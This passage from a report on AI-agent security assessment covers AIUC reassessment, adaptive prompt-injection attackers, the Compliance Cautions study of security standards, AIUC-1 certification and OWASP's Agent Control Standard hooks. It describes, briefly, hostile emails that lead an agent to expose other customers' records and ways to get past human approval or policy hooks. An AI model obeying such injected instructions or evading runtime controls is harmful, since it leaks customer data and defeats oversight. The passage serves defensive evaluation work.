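AIUC lists ten groups of changes that should prompt a new assessment. They include a new model version, an edited system prompt, a new tool, wider permissions and a larger customer base. Some, such as the discovery of a new kind of attack, happen without any decision by the company.

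Suppose one such change happens every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance that the tested configuration is still running $t$ days after the test is then $e^{-t/30}$. With a test every 90 days, the average over the whole period is

$$\frac{1}{90}\int_0^{90} e^{-t/30}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-3}}{3} \approx 0.32$$

On average, the score would describe the company's current configuration only 32% of the time. Testing every 30 days would raise that to 63%.

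However, most changes affect only part of the evidence. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Replacing the example agent's model would make the 50-email result out of date, but the server would still refuse requests for other customers' records. The company has to check that nothing else changed at the same time, because a new tool, for example, might have its own route to the database.

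The fourth premise is doubtful because the 50 emails were a fixed set, whereas a real attacker can revise an email after each failure. The attack success rate in CAISI's tests rose from 11% to 81% when testers wrote attacks for the specific model they were testing. An attacker can also adapt to the employee who approves replies, for instance by having the agent present another customer's details as an ordinary delivery update.

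Some controls work without recognising an attack, which is the best reason to trust them against an adaptive attacker. Rewording the email doesn't change which records the repaired server will release. The attacker would instead have to find a flaw in the server, take over a customer's login or steal the credential. These attacks are possible, but security teams have long experience testing for them.

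### Ranking deployments

The example company's score doesn't measure how much damage the agent could do. AIUC suggests recording the volume and sensitivity of the records an agent can reach, the value of the transactions it can make, the outside parties it can contact, and how long it takes to detect and reverse an error. An agent with access to two million medical records could score 100% and still be a greater risk than one that scores 60% and has access to 200 newsletter addresses. The score can also rank repairs to the same agent in the wrong order, as it did when fixing two lesser faults produced a higher score than closing off the customer database.

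Comparing agents that do the same job with the same data avoids the first problem, and comparing them check by check avoids the second. Let $x_i$ be 1 if agent $X$ passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails, and define $y_i$ in the same way for agent $Y$. $X$ has the better results without any weighting if

$$x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad x_i > y_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

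The fully repaired agent is better than the original in this sense. Two partly repaired agents, one with only C1 and C2 repaired and the other with only C3 repaired, can't be ranked this way because each passes a check that the other fails. To rank them, somebody has to judge which fault matters more and give a reason.

A false premise doesn't make the findings worthless. The table shows the narrower conclusion that the evidence can still support.

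| If this premise is false | The company can still conclude |
|---|---|
| The entries cover the serious harms | The team found no failure among the risks it looked for |
| The checks detect the failures under each entry | The particular faults tested for were absent |
| The assessed configuration keeps running | The agent met the requirements on the day of the test |
| The controls hold against an adaptive attacker | These 50 attacks failed, and the server limits what a successful one can reach |
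| The score ranks deployments by risk | The agent passes every check that a similar agent passes, and at least one more |

### Security problems under perfect compliance

Security checklists are older than AI agents, so research on earlier standards can test part of this argument. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for problems that would remain if an organisation followed a standard to the letter. They read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data (IRS Publication 1075), the payment card industry's standard (PCI DSS), and a standard for the electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6). At least three researchers read each standard, and the team discarded any issue they didn't all agree on. Four outside experts then assessed a third of the issues. An issue was "confirmed" if an expert had seen the problem or its effects in practice,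 and "plausible" if it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | High or extremely high risk | Experts assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts rejected only three issues, which is good support for the researchers' judgement. But the confirmations were uneven, with 35 of the 36 concerning tax data and payment cards. The electric grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine issues. The team also favoured the most serious issues when choosing what the experts would assess, so the 73% confirmation rate may not apply to the other 99 issues.

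About half of the issues (76) were processes that a standard didn't define well enough. The card standard, for example, had auditors search only a sample of systems for improperly stored card data, although software could easily search them all. Other requirements could make security worse. The tax standard required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their passwords down.

Another flaw in the tax standard also applies to agents. It required an inventory of devices but didn't require checking it against the devices that should be there, so an intruder's machine could end up on the official list. A company that builds its list of agents by scanning the network could likewise include an agent that an attacker had installed.

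The study shows that passing isn't enough for security. Stevens and colleagues didn't compare breaches at compliant and non-compliant organisations, so it doesn't show that checklists are useless. They also read each standard on its own, although organisations often have further defences. New York City's cyber command, for example, had a board that reviewed system changes and an automatic alert for new devices, which reduced or removed some of the problems. The retailer Target, the paper's best-known example, passed its card-security audit in September 2013 and suffered a large data breach that November, but one case can't show whether certification makes breaches rarer.

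The findings probably apply to agents in one important respect. All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST told the researchers that nobody had intended such programmes to be used that way. Automated scanners are designed to work through a list line by line. OWASP's entries also define less than the mandatory standards do. They have no pass criteria, so each scanner's developer has to write their own.

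### Do deployments that pass have fewer incidents?

Answering this requires comparing organisations that pass a checklist with similar ones that don't. Insurers are well placed to do this because they ask customers about their controls and later pay their claims, but a simple comparison can mislead.

Suppose that 2% of companies with dedicated security staff make a claim each year, compared with 5% of companies without such staff, and that a certificate has no effect on either group. If 80% of certified companies have security staff but only 20% of uncertified ones do, the claim rates are:

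$$\text{certified: } 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 2.6\%$$

$$\text{uncertified: } 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 4.4\%$$

Certified companies would make 41% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. This error, called confounding, can affect any comparison based on a voluntary certificate, such as one from the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme for basic security controls. Researchers can reduce it by comparing companies of similar size, industry and security budget, or by following the same companies before and after certification. The comparison of pinned and unpinned LiteLLM installations came closer to a fair experiment.

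A study of agents would also have to be large. If 2% of low-scoring agents and 1% of high-scoring agents had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies run that many, but an insurer or the vendor of a popular scanner might have enough customers. Neither OpenA2A, in tests of its own scanner, nor Huang, Halak and Kang, in their ATLAS-based ratings, compared scores with later incidents.

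Even a convincing result for ordinary IT would apply to only some of the eight checks. Pinned software, protected credentials and narrow permissions work much the same way whether a person or an agent uses them. Conventional systems provide much less evidence about whether a model will follow instructions in a hostile email, or whether an employee will keep closely reading an agent's fluent replies.

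### What a score rewards

At the example company, the security team chooses the scanner and decides which checks are not applicable. Either choice can raise the score even if the team fixes nothing. The team also reports the score to managers, who may judge the team by it.

A scoring rule can even discourage a good control. The card standard that Stevens and colleagues studied contained extra audit checks that applied only to organisations with a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring. An organisation without the safeguard couldn't fail those checks, so leaving it out was safer for anyone worried about fines. The researchers rated this flaw as low-risk, but an agent scorecard could easily repeat it. If a tool tests the quality of human approval only where approval exists, a company with no approval step avoids the test. The tool should treat the missing step as a failure, as C4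 does.

The timing of an audit can also affect the score. A card-security assessor told the researchers that organisations often delay repairs, then assign one or two full-time employees to them for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. An annual benchmark would likewise measure an agent at its best. The electric grid regulator could fine companies for faults they found and reported themselves, and the grid expert thought this discouraged them from looking. A manager who criticises a team whenever a new check lowers its score creates the same incentive on a smaller scale.

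Some laws reward compliance directly. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document from NIST AI 600-1. If lawmakers extended similar protection to AI guidance, companies would have a reason to produce reports under NIST headings whether or not the work reduced risk. But it could also lead companies to adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped.

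Vendors have a commercial interest in the lists. When OWASP promoted the 2026 edition in September, it also announced four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Palo Alto Networks contributes to the OWASP lists, and its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* presents one of the company's products as a way to put the agentic list into practice. Microsoft promotes its free Agent Governance Toolkit as the first to address all ten agentic risks. "Address" could mean anything from a single rule to a thorough defence, so the claim has the same weakness as a scorecard that counts one test as a full assessment.

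Zenity has an especially large role. It developed agent techniques with MITRE, and Rock Lambros, who helped lead the 2026 LLM list, is its director of AI standards and governance, according to TechIntelPro. These ties don't show that anyone distorted the list. A more realistic concern is that sponsors will put more effort into risks their products can detect than into those that need a change in how a company works. Still, many people who study attacks on agents work for companies that sell defences, and a list written without them would probably be worse. Not all of OWASP's advice favours vendors either, since removing an unnecessary tool or permission usually costs nothing.

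Engineers tend to fix the weaknesses that the score measures. Keeping some test attacks secret from them would help, because they couldn't adjust the agent to pass those tests.

### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 standard, which AIUC launched in 2025, partly replaces self-assessment with outside auditors and gives the certifier a financial stake in the result. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC maps these controls to MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP agentic list.

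*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to do the audits. The company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the company close them and attacks the agents in tests. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Most organisations take four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

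This is much better evidence than a settings file for the premise that checks detect failures. In a hypothetical example, AIUC pairs a review of which tools an agent may use with a test that attempts unauthorised actions and access to restricted data. A tester applying this to the example agent would try to make it open a second customer's record, and would find the failure of C3 even if the settings looked correct. AIUC's example also treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control that a company may select, so it seems a company could obtain the certificate without repairing C4.

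AIUC-1 also helps with changes after the assessment. It requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results. Between tests, the company still has to reassess the agent whenever something important changes.

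The benefit of testing with more prompts is harder to judge when attackers adapt. Thousands of prompts are far more than the example company's 50 emails, but the number doesn't show whether the testers revised their attacks in response to the agent's defences. Buyers should ask about this too.

One of Zeltser's three concerns about the certificate's independence is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The card standard had a similar flaw. Its rules applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so an organisation with no protection elsewhere could pass. Stevens and colleagues say the card industry changed that rule in the standard's next version after they reported it.

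The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The third concern is that AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

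AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC wants the price of insurance to reflect how safe an agent is, much as drivers can pay less to insure a car with airbags. The risk of losing money distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate investors whenever a rated bond failed. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, how many certified companies buy the insurance and which harms the policies cover. Undiscovered thefts and harms excluded by a policy don't produce claims.

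Claims on the insurance could eventually provide evidence about whether deployments with higher scores are less risky. An insurer that holds both test results and claims could publish claim rates for agents with better and worse results, grouped by the kind of work and data involved. If agents with better results didn't have fewer claims than similar agents with worse results, customers would learn that the tests were measuring the wrong things.

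### The Agent Control Standard

Audits and tests still leave gaps between one assessment and the next. OWASP's Agent Control Standard (ACS) applies rules to an agent while it runs. Fogel (2026), writing for the security company Pillar, a founding contributor, dates its first public version to 27 May 2026. In September OWASP announced that its generative AI project had received the standard as a donation. (Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials but is a separate project.)

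OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way for agent platforms to provide "hooks", points in an agent's work where other software can apply a policy. If the example agent asks to look up a record, a hook could pass the request to a policy that checks the record against the customer on the ticket. The policy could allow, refuse or change the lookup before it runs.

The policy still applies when the company replaces the model or edits the prompt, so there is more reason to assume that the assessed configuration keeps running. It also helps against adaptive attackers, for the same reason that the server's limit on records does.

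The company has to write the policy that the standard's hooks apply. A policy that allows every lookup would use the hooks correctly but provide no protection. A scanner that recorded a pass just because ACS was switched on would repeat the mistake of rewarding Cursor's allowlist. According to Fogel, only a small core of the standard is mandatory, so two products that support it may offer very different protection.

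Buyers should find out whether a product can block an action or only record it. The roadmap in the Agent Control Standard's code repository schedules support for blocking and changing actions through MCP for the third version, after logging and inventories. Blocking also depends on the agent platform. Gen, a security company with a competing proposal, found that it could block an action on one platform but could not see it on another, because the second platform never reported it. A common standard could solve this problem, but only on platforms that adopt it.

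Hooks also don't stop an attacker who bypasses the agent, such as someone who has stolen the plaintext credential, so the example company still has to repair C2. It should keep the server's limit on records and use the hook as a second barrier. The hook's log would list each refused attempt by the model to open a record it shouldn't, and the company could investigate whether a hostile email or an ordinary mistake caused it.
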